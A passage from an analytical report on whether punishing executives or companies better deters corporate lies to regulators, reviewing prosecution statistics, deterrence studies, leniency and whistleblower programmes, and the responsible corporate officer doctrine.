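Forkner's acquittal was one of many defeats for prosecutors who charged individuals over corporate scandals. In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, Buell (2024) reviewed 60 criminal cases over mortgage securities, the Libor interest rate and currency trading. These produced only 13 prison sentences, although American federal prosecutors normally win nearly every case. Buell counts a single prison sentence among more than a dozen prosecutions over BP, Volkswagen, General Motors and Boeing. Liang and Schmidt both went to prison over the Volkswagen fraud, so his count is slightly too low, but the record is still poor.

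The deterrent effect of personal punishment depends on how likely the punishment is and how people respond to the threat. Researchers know much more about the likelihood than about the response.

### How often prosecutors charge anyone

The most detailed figures come from *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015), which covers the 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors brought related charges against company officers or employees in 104 of those cases, or 34%.

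Prosecutors charged 414 people, including 13 presidents, 26 chief executives, 28 chief financial officers and 59 vice-presidents. Most of the others were middle managers. About one in six held one of the top three posts. That share is not obviously too low, because a company has one chief executive and may have hundreds of middle managers. A better measure would be the share of guilty chief executives whom prosecutors charge, but nobody knows how many are guilty.

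Of the 414 people, 266 pleaded guilty and another 42 lost at trial. Eleven were acquitted, 52 had their charges dismissed before trial, and nine had their convictions reversed on appeal. Garrett considers this failure rate far higher than usual for white-collar cases. Only 128 of the 308 people convicted (42%) were jailed, for an average of 40 months. Fines averaged $382,000 among the 144 people who paid them.

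These figures don't give the chance that a guilty manager goes to prison, because they leave out guilty people whom prosecutors never charged. If five people at each of the 306 companies had taken part in the crime, the 128 who received jail time would be about 8% of them. If the authorities also catch only one company in ten, a manager considering the crime faces about a 0.8% chance of prison. To deter the manager in the earlier example, who stood to gain a $1 million bonus by approving false test results, prison would then have to be as bad as losing about $120 million. After discovery, the company is much more likely than the manager to be punished, because it nearly always has to pay something to settle.

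Prosecutors have done better in the past. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, they charged more than 1,100 people and convicted 839, according to Woll (2021). Many of the failed lenders were small, which made it easier to link the fraud to the person in charge. From 1995 to 2016, white-collar cases fell from 17.6% to 9.6% of federal prosecutions. Woll partly blames judges, who have narrowed white-collar offences and overturned convictions since the turn of the century.

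Buell finds two further obstacles in the trial records. Fraud law is harder to apply to a legitimate business than to a pure swindle, because the line between hard bargaining and crime is less clear. Prosecutors also usually have to start with junior staff, whose documents show what they did and knew, and jurors may then see the defendant as someone who was just doing a job. Hiring more prosecutors would produce more charges but wouldn't remove either obstacle.

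### Did the Yates memo change the odds?

If the 2015 memo had worked as intended, prosecutors would have charged individuals in a larger share of corporate settlements. Garrett (2019), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, found no meaningful change, though the exact result depends on the years compared. The last row of the table uses rates from his research that The Nation reported.

| Share before the memo | Share after the memo |
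|---|---|
| 34% (2001–2014) | About 17% (2015–2018) |
| 34% (2001–2014) | 32% (2017–2018) |
| 20% (2012–2014) | About 24% (2016–2018) |

The apparent halving in the first row is misleading. In 2015 the Justice Department made non-prosecution agreements with many Swiss banks that had sheltered American taxpayers' money, and none of those cases included charges against individuals. The other two comparisons point in opposite directions and rest on few cases. Prosecutors charged someone in 15 of the 47 agreements of 2017 and 2018, so charges in two or three more would have raised the share by about five percentage points. Prosecutors can also charge people after the company settles, so any count understates the eventual share for the most recent years.

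Garrett found much the same among public companies that faced prosecution. Prosecutors also charged employees in 25% of those cases from 2001 to 2012, and in 28% from 2001 to 2018.

Yockey had predicted that the memo would change little because prosecutors were already pursuing individuals wherever they could. But Rosenstein said in 2018 that prosecutors had not strictly enforced the memo in some cases, so its results are limited evidence of what a tougher policy would do. Consistent enforcement might have had more effect.

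There is also little sign that offering companies more leniency leads to more prosecutions of individuals. In 2016 the department began a pilot programme for companies that reported their own foreign bribery, partly to help prosecutors reach people whose conduct they would otherwise have missed. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2020), the full version of Garrett's study, found no evidence that the programme had helped in this way. The department had published 13 decisions not to charge a company under the approach. Only one, involving the technology company Cognizant, came with charges against individuals, and the department dropped those in 2025. This is a bad sign for the policy of March 2026, which offers every kind of company a similar bargain.

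### Other lies to regulators

Garrett's figures cover all kinds of corporate crime. Prosecutions for deceiving regulators are too rare to produce useful statistics, but the best-known cases show how much the punishment varies.

| Company and deception | Individuals | Company |
|---|---|---|
| GlaxoSmithKline: alleged concealment of how it promoted a drug | In-house lawyer Lauren Stevens, charged with obstruction and false statements; acquitted in 2011 | Guilty plea and $3 billion in 2012, mostly for other conduct |
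| Wells Fargo: misleading bank examiners about sales misconduct | Senior executive Carrie Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination; three years' probation in 2023 | $3 billion in 2020 for the sales misconduct itself |
| Magellan Diagnostics: hiding a fault in its lead tests | A grand jury indicted the former chief executive and two other managers for fraud in 2023 | Guilty plea in 2024; $42 million |
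| Cruise: a robotaxi crash report that left out the dragging of a pedestrian | No charges | Deferred prosecution agreement in 2024; $500,000 fine |
| Hino Motors: false emissions data for truck engines | No charges announced with the company's plea | Guilty plea in 2025; more than $1.6 billion |

Most of the company payments covered more than deceiving regulators. Wells Fargo paid for years of opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, while Tolstedt's conviction concerned what she hid from the examiners looking into the practice. Comparing the company's $3 billion with her sentence therefore doesn't show how the law weighs punishing companies against punishing executives.

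Tolstedt's case also shows that a regulator can punish an executive personally without persuading a jury. The judge in her criminal case fined her $100,000, but in the same year the banking regulator fined her $17 million and banned her from the industry. In the criminal case against Stevens, the judge acquitted her as soon as the prosecution had finished presenting its evidence, partly because she had relied on advice from outside lawyers.

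The $500,000 fine was trivial for Cruise, which had received billions of dollars from General Motors. Losing the regulators' trust harmed it far more. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in October 2023, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The chief executive resigned the next month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. As with Volkswagen's unsold diesel models, the agency's power to withhold permission was a more immediate threat than prosecution.

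General Motors paid $900 million in the ignition switch case of 2015. Garrett (2016) objected in *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* that the company avoided a conviction and that nobody faced charges over defects that killed more than a hundred people.

### An experiment that changes only the target

Very few studies compare threatening the manager with threatening the company. *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations* compares them in an economic experiment. The rules called for full compliance (the spirit of the law) but enforced only a lower minimum (the letter of the law). Managers were more likely to do only the minimum, and less likely to comply fully, when the sanction fell on the whole firm than when it fell on the individual manager.

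The researchers had predicted this from two psychological theories. According to the first, people identify with the groups they belong to, and according to the second, they bend rules only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. A manager who does the legal minimum for the firm's sake can feel loyal rather than dishonest, and a threat to the firm may encourage that way of thinking.

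This experiment is the best available evidence that it matters whether the manager or the company is punished, because differences between companies or offences can't explain the result. It applies most directly to half-truths. A company that answers a regulator's questions accurately but volunteers nothing may be keeping to the letter of the law, and the experiment suggests that personal sanctions would make its managers more forthcoming. An outright lie breaks even the minimum rule, so evidence that personal sanctions move managers from minimal to full compliance doesn't show that they would stop a liar. The laboratory setting also doesn't reproduce a manager's salary, career and loyalty to colleagues.

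### Prison for price-fixing

Price-fixing offers better evidence from real companies, because American courts regularly send executives to prison for it. In 2007, Deloitte surveyed about 200 large companies for the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition regulator, and asked which penalties did most to discourage breaches of competition law. The companies ranked criminal penalties first and the disqualification of directors second, both of which fall on individuals, followed by bad publicity, fines and private claims for damages.

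Price-fixing had been a crime in Britain since 2003, with a maximum sentence of five years, but at the time of the survey no one had gone to prison under the new law, and the first convictions came only in 2008. Companies feared a punishment that nobody had yet received, which suggests that the possibility of prison has some effect. However, the survey produced only a ranking. It gives no estimate of how many cartels prison prevents or how much larger a fine would have to be to prevent as many. Respondents also had an obvious reason to worry more about their own punishment than about the company's.

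Scott Hammond, a former head of criminal enforcement in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, also said that investigators had found cartels operating in Europe and Asia that stayed out of the United States because the executives didn't want to risk jail. The European Commission can impose very large fines but can't imprison anyone, so this looks like evidence that the threat of prison in particular deterred them.

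But the two systems differ in more than prison. Customers in the United States can sue for three times their losses. American criminal fines are also large. Snyder's *Individual Accountability for Antitrust Crimes*, a speech he gave as an official in the division, cites more than $2.5 billion in one year from financial firms over the currency market. An executive who avoids the American market avoids the lawsuits and fines as well as prison. Officials also hear about such decisions from executives they have caught, who may not be typical.

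A 1981 study of white bread prices in American cities, by the economists Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak, suggests that the threat of losing money can deter more than the threat of personal punishment. It found that bakers' markups were lower when the Justice Department stepped up enforcement and customers could credibly threaten large damages claims. The economists attributed the effect mainly to those claims, because criminal penalties were small at the time. Unlike the survey, the study measured what companies did, but it doesn't show how bakers would have reacted to the longer prison terms that American courts impose today.

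### When Congress added the company

The Elkins Act of 1903 made railroads, and not just their employees, liable for secret rebates, as Beale recounts. The Interstate Commerce Commission had asked Congress for this change in 1891. The New York Central was fined a total of $108,000 under the act, or about $2.7 million in 2016 dollars.

The same Act abolished imprisonment for the offence. Congress thus replaced a severe personal penalty that the commission struggled to impose with a fine that it could impose on the company. Nobody counted the rebates before and after, so the episode is evidence of what experienced officials thought, rather than a measure of deterrence. It is still consistent with the British survey, because managers may fear prison more than anything else and a law that relies on it can still fail if juries won't convict.

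### What managers say they would do

Other researchers survey managers directly. Each respondent reads short stories, called vignettes, about a manager who breaks the law, and says how likely they would be to do the same. The researchers vary details such as the chance of discovery to separate the effect of one detail from another, which is hard to do with real cases.

Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, gave such stories about two environmental offences to two groups of business managers. The managers were most discouraged by credible legal sanctions and by the likelihood and seriousness of being found out by people who mattered to them, including business associates. Being found out harms a manager personally, which a fine on the company may not do. An agency could increase that harm simply by naming the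 managers responsible.

*Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (2007), however, found that the threat of legal action had no direct effect on how likely another sample of American managers were to offend. What mattered was whether they thought the act was ethical and what consequences they expected from being associated with it. Legal threats may still have worked indirectly by shaping those views. Managers were also more willing to offend when a supervisor had told them to, which is how several Volkswagen engineers explained their conduct.

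A 1996 study by the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson helps reconcile the two. Respondents who thought an offence was seriously wrong hardly considered its costs and benefits, but those with weaker objections responded to threats of punishment. Sanctions may therefore matter mainly for the minority of managers who would consider lying, in which case an average across all managers would understate the effect on them.

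None of these surveys shows whether targeting executives or companies deters better, because their main results concern legal sanctions in general. They also measure intentions, which managers report without the pressure of a threatened product launch or a superior demanding a quick answer. Respondents may also overstate their honesty or their fear of the law.

Survey respondents are told the odds of being punished, but real offenders may not know them. *How to Punish a Corporation* summarises research showing that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chance of being caught and punished. That research mostly concerns street crime, so it may not apply to executives with lawyers. If it does, prosecutors could raise the real risk of prison and still deter few people unless managers noticed the change.

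### The wider evidence on punishment

The largest summary of the evidence is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes such reviews of social policy research. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of how laws, inspections and penalties affect corporate offending. They then converted the results to a common scale and averaged those similar enough to combine.

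The table shows their average correlations for studies that compared people or companies at one point in time. Zero means no relationship, one means a perfect relationship, and a positive number means that tougher measures went with less crime.

| Measure | Whose offending | Number of results | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
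| Punitive sanctions | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Several types of measure | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several types of measure | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The estimates for punishment alone are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even if the company figure of 0.08 were exact, punishment would account for less than 1% of the variation in offending. The few studies that followed offending over time found no reliable effect either.

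The first two rows are not evidence that fining companies works better than punishing people. The review grouped studies by whose offending they measured, so a study of individual managers' offending might also have involved threats to the company. The difference between 0.03 and 0.08 is also well within the margin of error.

The review doesn't prove that punishment is useless, either. Most of its averages rest on fewer than ten studies, and those studies examined the penalties authorities actually used, which were often mild and unlikely to be imposed. A study of small fines can't show what a serious risk of prison would do. But the less rigorous studies tended to find stronger effects, so better research might well reduce the estimates further.

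In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) found, using 80 results from 58 studies, that combining approaches such as laws, inspections and penalties had a small but statistically significant effect. Among single approaches, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did not do so consistently. Combining approaches here doesn't mean prosecuting an executive and fining the company together, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that either penalty would work well alone.

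Inspections probably help because they make discovery more likely. The economist Mark Cohen found that US Coast Guard monitoring reduced oil spills, and that the frequency of inspections mattered more than the severity of penalties. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, similarly argue from psychological research that governments need to detect and punish most of the individuals and companies that commit crimes, and that company liability is vital to deterring the people inside the company. A policy that leaves nobody charged in two thirds of settlements falls well short of that standard.

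### What managers lose after false accounts

Researchers have studied false financial statements more thoroughly than other corporate lies. Filing them is much like deceiving a safety agency, because American listed companies must file their accounts with a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2008 the finance professors Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin published a study of all 788 federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to September 2006. They traced what happened to the 2,206 people the authorities had identified as responsible.

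By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those were openly dismissed. Many also lost money on their shares, paid fines or faced restrictions on future employment. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28%, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

Managers therefore face substantial personal losses even when prosecutors never charge them. An executive considering a false report should expect dismissal if the authorities discover it and name those responsible. But the study covers only people whom the authorities named, so it omits anyone who hid their part. It also measures only what offenders lost, so it can't show how many other managers told the truth for fear of the same losses.

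A change in Nevada law comes closer to testing the effect of personal liability. In 2001 the state limited damages claims against company directors and officers to cases of intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of the law. The law professor Michal Barzuza and the economist David Smith found in 2014 that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts they later had to correct.

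Much of this gap probably exists because companies with poor reporting chose Nevada, though Barzuza and Smith found some evidence that the law itself made misreporting more common. The law weakened personal liability without changing the company's liability under federal law, so it isolates the effect of personal liability better than most evidence does. It is weaker evidence about deliberate lies, because Nevada's managers remained liable for those.

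No published study appears to have compared how companies behaved before and after the Yates memo. Because the government doesn't measure corporate crime, Lund and Sarin (2021) used three substitutes to study the same period in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*: banks' reports of suspicious transactions involving their own insiders, consumer complaints about financial firms, and whistleblower tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission. All three rose during the 2010s, when prosecutors charged few individuals and relied mainly on corporate fines.

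Lund and Sarin also found that more public companies were facing prosecution for a second time. These repeat offenders paid fines about twice as large as other companies did, but the fines were still tiny relative to the companies' size. Lund and Sarin conclude that fines alone are unlikely to deter enough crime, and recommend pursuing guilty individuals and the executives who enable their crimes.

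The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Reports may have risen because whistleblowers heard about large rewards or consumers discovered a new complaints service. Lund and Sarin reply that complaints about mortgages fell after July 2016 while other complaints rose, so familiarity with the service can't be the whole explanation. But large companies have more employees who might break the law, and would be prosecuted more often even if fines deterred each employee equally well. Prosecutions of companies also fell, by 29% between 2004 and 2014. Any real increase in crime could have come from less pressure on companies, on individuals, or both.

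### Lies that never reach the data

Nearly all of this research counts only detected offences. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* points out that the true rate of corporate crime is very hard to know, because fraud relies on deceit and tends to go undetected. An increase in recorded cases may mean that companies are lying more or that investigators are working harder, and a new policy can easily change both at once.

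Deterrence is harder to measure when companies lie to regulators, because the lies can corrupt the records that researchers use. American factories measure much of their own water pollution and report the results to the authorities. Suppose a factory exceeds its limit in ten months of the year, and the government then threatens its managers with prison. If recorded breaches fall from ten to two, the managers may have cleaned up the discharge or started to falsify the readings, and the official data would look the same either way. In a 2007 report to the Justice Department, *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?*, Simpson, Garner and Gibbs found little evidence that any type of sanction reduced environmental violations. Even a clear reduction would have needed independent measurements to confirm it.

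Few of the studies concern lies to regulators. The others cover offences such as oil spills and price-fixing, which are often easier to discover, so the results may overstate how well personal punishment or a fine would deter a lie that only a few colleagues know about.

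## Does personal liability bring out the truth or bury it?

When only a few colleagues know about a lie, an agency usually learns of it because one of them talks or leaves a record. Personal liability affects both. An engineer who fears prison may confess early and name the director who gave the order, or may delete emails, hire a lawyer and say nothing. The choice depends largely on what the engineer gets for confessing and who controls what the government hears.

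### Reasons to keep quiet

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give evidence that would incriminate them, so the threat of prosecution can deprive the government of its best witness and leave the company with little to report. A 2015 analysis on the legal news site Global Compliance News noted that the Yates memo, which made credit depend on providing facts about individuals, didn't explain how a company could earn full credit if an executive refused to talk. The law firm BakerHostetler predicted that more companies would stay silent or fight the case. Nobody knows how many did, because companies don't disclose decisions not to report their own crimes.

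People who expect an investigation may also destroy evidence. In August 2015, shortly before Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device, one of its lawyers told colleagues that an order to preserve documents was coming. About 40 employees then deleted thousands of documents. The possibility of prison for destroying records didn't stop them, though some may have wanted to protect the company rather than themselves.

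Managers can avoid guilty knowledge by not asking questions. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge, as Judge Rakoff noted, but the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) is strict. A person must believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who suspects that test results are false and tells an engineer not to send the report probably meets that test. A manager who sets an unrealistic target, hears that the team has met it and asks nothing more probably doesn't, because carelessness isn't enough. Not asking makes that manager safer from prosecution but removes a chance to stop the lie.

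Some people avoid inconvenient facts even when they face no punishment. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, participants could find out for free whether the option that paid them more would hurt someone else. About 44% chose not to find out. The stakes were a few dollars, so the experiment is little help in estimating how much the fear of prison adds to this avoidance.

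### When the company does the talking

A company can often get answers that prosecutors can't. Its lawyers interview employees, who usually have to cooperate or risk dismissal. The lawyers begin with an "Upjohn warning", named after a 1981 Supreme Court case, in which they explain that they represent only the company and that it may pass the employees' answers to the government. Employees who lie in these interviews can also be prosecuted. In 2004 former executives of the software company Computer Associates pleaded guilty to obstruction after lying to the company's outside lawyers.

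These interviews produce information quickly, but the company chooses what to emphasise. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* warns that prosecutors may pick their suspects from information the company offers, while the senior people who control the negotiations stay out of trouble. A company has good reason to offer junior names, because it earns credit for naming someone and the crime looks less serious if nobody senior took part. Many of the middle managers whom prosecutors charge may still have committed the crimes themselves, so this incentive doesn't prove that most of them are scapegoats.

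A case about Libor, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' estimates of their borrowing costs, shows how heavily the government can rely on a company's lawyers to investigate. In April 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, asked Deutsche Bank to "voluntarily" have outside lawyers investigate whether it had submitted misleading figures. *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes what followed. Over nearly five years, the law firm Paul Weiss held almost 200 interviews with more than 50 employees and reviewed 158 million documents. Officials told the firm whom to interview and asked one of its partners to question an employee as if he were a prosecutor. The government interviewed nobody at the bank until late 2013.

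Gavin Black, a trader in London, had three of these interviews without a lawyer of his own. The partner in charge testified that employees basically had to cooperate or find a new job. Black denied trying to influence the rate improperly and said some of his messages were jokes. Paul Weiss passed Black's answers to the government and described how he would probably respond to further questions.

Judge Colleen McMahon found that the government had "outsourced its investigation" to the bank. Because officials had directed the interviews, she concluded that the government had forced Black to answer, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. Her finding applied only to the motion before her and was based on a record the government had declined to complete. She left Black's conviction in place because prosecutors had not used his answers against him.

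The Justice Department had already seen the danger and in March 2019 revised its foreign bribery policy to promise that it would not direct companies' internal investigations. Massey, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *U.S. v. Connolly*, advise companies to record that they are investigating for their shareholders' benefit and to keep their own plan separate from the government's requests. These steps protect the prosecution's case more than they protect employees, who may still have to choose between answering questions and losing their jobs.

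Cooperating helped Deutsche Bank avoid a conviction. It paid $775 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, though one subsidiary pleaded guilty. *The Deutsche Bank LIBOR Case* (Feldberg and Carwile, 2024) compares a draft of the agreed facts with the final version. The draft had a section on management's awareness and tolerance of the misconduct, which the final version headed "DB Management". The final version also left out most of the senior managers and a statement that managers had "recklessly disregarded" information. Prosecutors may have lacked evidence for those passages. But the bank had told them that senior management's lack of awareness was critical to their decision on charges, so it had a strong interest in the changes.

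At sentencing, McMahon said the government had used Black, his colleague Matthew Connolly and a few others as "proxy wrongdoers". In January 2022 an appeals court reversed both men's convictions. Justia's *United States v. Connolly* (2022) explains that prosecutors had not shown that the submissions the traders influenced were false, because the bank might have been able to borrow at those rates. The company paid and the employees it had helped to incriminate went free, as in the Boeing case, where Forkner's lawyers also called him a scapegoat.

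Employees can sue a company that blames them unfairly. Connolly sought $150 million from Deutsche Bank, accusing it of lying to prosecutors, and settled in July 2024, according to Stempel's *Exonerated trader settles $150 million lawsuit against Deutsche Bank*. Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank Sued by Bankers Blamed in Monte Paschi Scandal* (2025) reports that other former managers sued the bank in London, claiming that an audit report had wrongly implicated them in an Italian accounting scandal. The prospect of such suits may make companies more careful about whom they name, but Connolly's settlement came more than five years after his conviction.

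### Immunity for the first to confess

Cartel enforcement offers employees a better deal. Under *7-3.000*, the antitrust crimes section of the Department of Justice's manual, the first company to report a cartel can avoid criminal charges if it meets certain conditions. If it reports before an investigation begins, its current employees who cooperate also avoid charges. If it reports after an investigation has begun, the company may still qualify, but prosecutors decide whether to protect its employees.

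An employee can also apply alone before the authorities learn of the cartel. *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program* describes the resulting friction between a company and its guilty employees as intentional. If a company delays, one of its managers may report it first. Personal liability strengthens the policy because immunity is worth far more to someone who might otherwise go to prison. At Deutsche Bank, employees' answers helped the company win leniency, but under this policy the company's confession can also protect the employees.

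Maria Bigoni and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants could form cartels and report one another. When the first to report received immunity, high fines deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of discovering one themselves, because participants feared that their partners would report them.

Leniency applications start a large share of real cartel cases. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a survey in which these applications accounted for about half of the cartel cases detected in Canada, Germany, Korea and New Zealand, and 80% in the European Union. In Spain, they led to 36 of the 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022. These figures don't show how many cartels would have stayed hidden without leniency, because authorities may have looked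 less hard for other cases once confessions started arriving.

Miller (2009) addressed that problem in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, using 20 years of American cases. Cartel discoveries rose after the current leniency policy began in 1993 and later fell back, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Steffen Brenner found no comparable rise in detections after the European Union introduced its first leniency programme in 1996. That programme gave companies less certainty about their reward, and individual managers had less to gain from it because they faced no threat of prison.

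Most confessions also come late. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80% to 90% of American leniency applications arrived after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. Leniency therefore seems mainly to help prosecutors finish cases, or extend them to related cartels, once companies fear discovery.

Companies also consider the penalties that leniency doesn't remove. Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, and Lapenta lists private damages claims and the risk of criminal sanctions among the possible reasons. The OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016. But a later OECD comparison, which excludes the United States, still shows fewer applications in 2022–2024 than in 2015–2017.

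### Rewards for witnesses and credit for companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In fiscal 2023 it received more than 18,000 tips and awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people, including $279 million to one person. Most tips never earn an award, so the number of tips is a poor measure of how much fraud the program reveals.

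In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim part of the money recovered. In other industries, employees exposed only 14%. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

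The commission doesn't offer amnesty, and it pays nothing to a whistleblower convicted of a related crime, so its awards are more likely to bring forward an innocent colleague who saw the false test results than the engineer who wrote them. Antitrust enforcers now offer both rewards and immunity. According to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, the division made its first award in January 2026, paying $1 million for a tip that led to a $3.28 million fine on the car auction company EBLOCK. An official said that employees now had a reason to report to the division before their companies did.

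Policies that reward only the company have a weaker effect on the people who know the facts. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, but it can still recommend prosecuting individual managers. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves after regulators had inspected them or otherwise increased scrutiny. Garrett's research on the foreign bribery programme suggests that giving the company credit doesn't reliably expose the people responsible either.

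### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation goes furthest in giving up punishment to get information. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

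The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA discovers a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

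NASA has received more than two million reports, many about errors that nobody else would have recorded. These reports are the best example of people volunteering information against themselves, but it is unclear how many accidents they prevented, because flying also became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

The protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations, and NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names attached. A related scheme for airline employees excludes intentional falsification. Someone who knowingly lied to a regulator would get no protection from either. If immunity extended to deliberate lies, an employee could lie and confess only if someone became suspicious.

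### When exposure produces information

Aviation's approach is still useful before a mistake becomes a lie. When Forkner wrote that he had unknowingly misled regulators, he could have corrected the record without admitting an offence, but Boeing might then have lost its cheap pilot training. An employee in that position needs protection from the employer as well as from the state. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of employees who blew the whistle under their own names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

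Someone who has lied deliberately needs a dependable reward for confessing quickly. American law provides one for some lies in court. Under one perjury statute, a witness who admits a lie during the same proceeding can escape prosecution if the lie hasn't yet affected the case or come to light. The false statements statute, section 1001, has no such rule, so an employee who lies to an agency and corrects the lie the next day has still committed a crime and has to rely on the prosecutor's mercy. A similar rule for lies to agencies, with a short deadline, would give that employee a reason to speak before the agency acted on the lie.

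Immunity works best when several people know the secret and each can report it without going through the company. Suppose five people know about a false test result, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in any year. The secret has a 28% chance of lasting five years. If immunity raises each person's chance of reporting to 10%, the secret's chance of lasting falls to 7%. If only two people know, it is 60% without immunity and 35% with it. When so few people know about a lie, agencies also need inspections and independent tests, which can reveal the deception directly and make a confession more urgent.

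## Can executives be held responsible without proving what they knew?

Immunity and rewards help prosecutors prove what an executive knew, but some laws don't require that proof. An American food or drug executive can go to prison for failing to prevent a violation that their job gave them the power to prevent, and British regulators can fine a bank manager for the same kind of failure. American law also makes chief executives sign their companies' accounts so that they can't easily plead ignorance.

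### The responsible corporate officer

The American rule began with a drug wholesaler in Buffalo, New York, that repacked manufacturers' drugs under its own label and shipped some that were adulterated or mislabelled. A jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, of three misdemeanours, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. In *United States v. Dotterweich*, Frankfurter (1943) wrote for the majority that everyone with a "responsible share" in an illegal shipment commits the offence. He accepted that this could be hard on some people, but said Congress had preferred to put the hardship on those who could at least find out what they were shipping, rather than on customers who couldn't protect themselves.

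Frankfurter declined to define which employees had a responsible share. The Court gave a clearer test 32 years later, in a case about rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Burger (1975), in *United States v. Park*, held that prosecutors must show that an executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the executive failed to do so. Being president of the company is not enough by itself.

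Executives can defend themselves by arguing that they were powerless to prevent the violation. They must produce some evidence of this, but prosecutors still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive had that power. Delegation is a much weaker defence once an executive has been warned. Acme's president, John Park, testified that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive. But the Food and Drug Administration had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where mostly the same people were in charge of sanitation.

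The penalties in both cases were light. Park paid $50 on each of five counts. Dotterweich paid $500 on each of three and served 60 days' probation. Today a first offence carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. If prosecutors prove intent to defraud, the maximum prison term rises to three years.

A conviction can also end a career. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers over the drug's misleading marketing. None went to prison, but they paid $34.5 million between them and were barred from federal health programmes for 12 years. An appeals court later told the government to justify the length of the ban.

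### Three months in prison over contaminated eggs

Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. For years, tests of the hens and barns had found salmonella increasingly often, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. Father and son each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour as responsible officers. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

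The appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Murphy (2016), in *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster*, wrote that the two men were being punished for their own negligence in failing to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did. A second judge agreed only because he read the Park decision as requiring negligence. The dissenting judge called the conduct almost wholly blameless, since the law hadn't required the company to test its eggs for most of the period. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2017, according to AVMA's *Egg executives exhaust appeals over prison sentences* (2017).

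*Quality Egg, Company Owner And Top Executive Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, describes how the company also put false expiry dates on old eggs to mislead state regulators, and how its employees bribed a federal inspector to release substandard eggs. The company pleaded guilty to both offences and paid a $6.79 million fine. Charging the DeCosters with either offence would have required proving what they knew and intended. Prosecutors instead charged them over the unsafe eggs, and the judge took the deception into account when he sentenced them.

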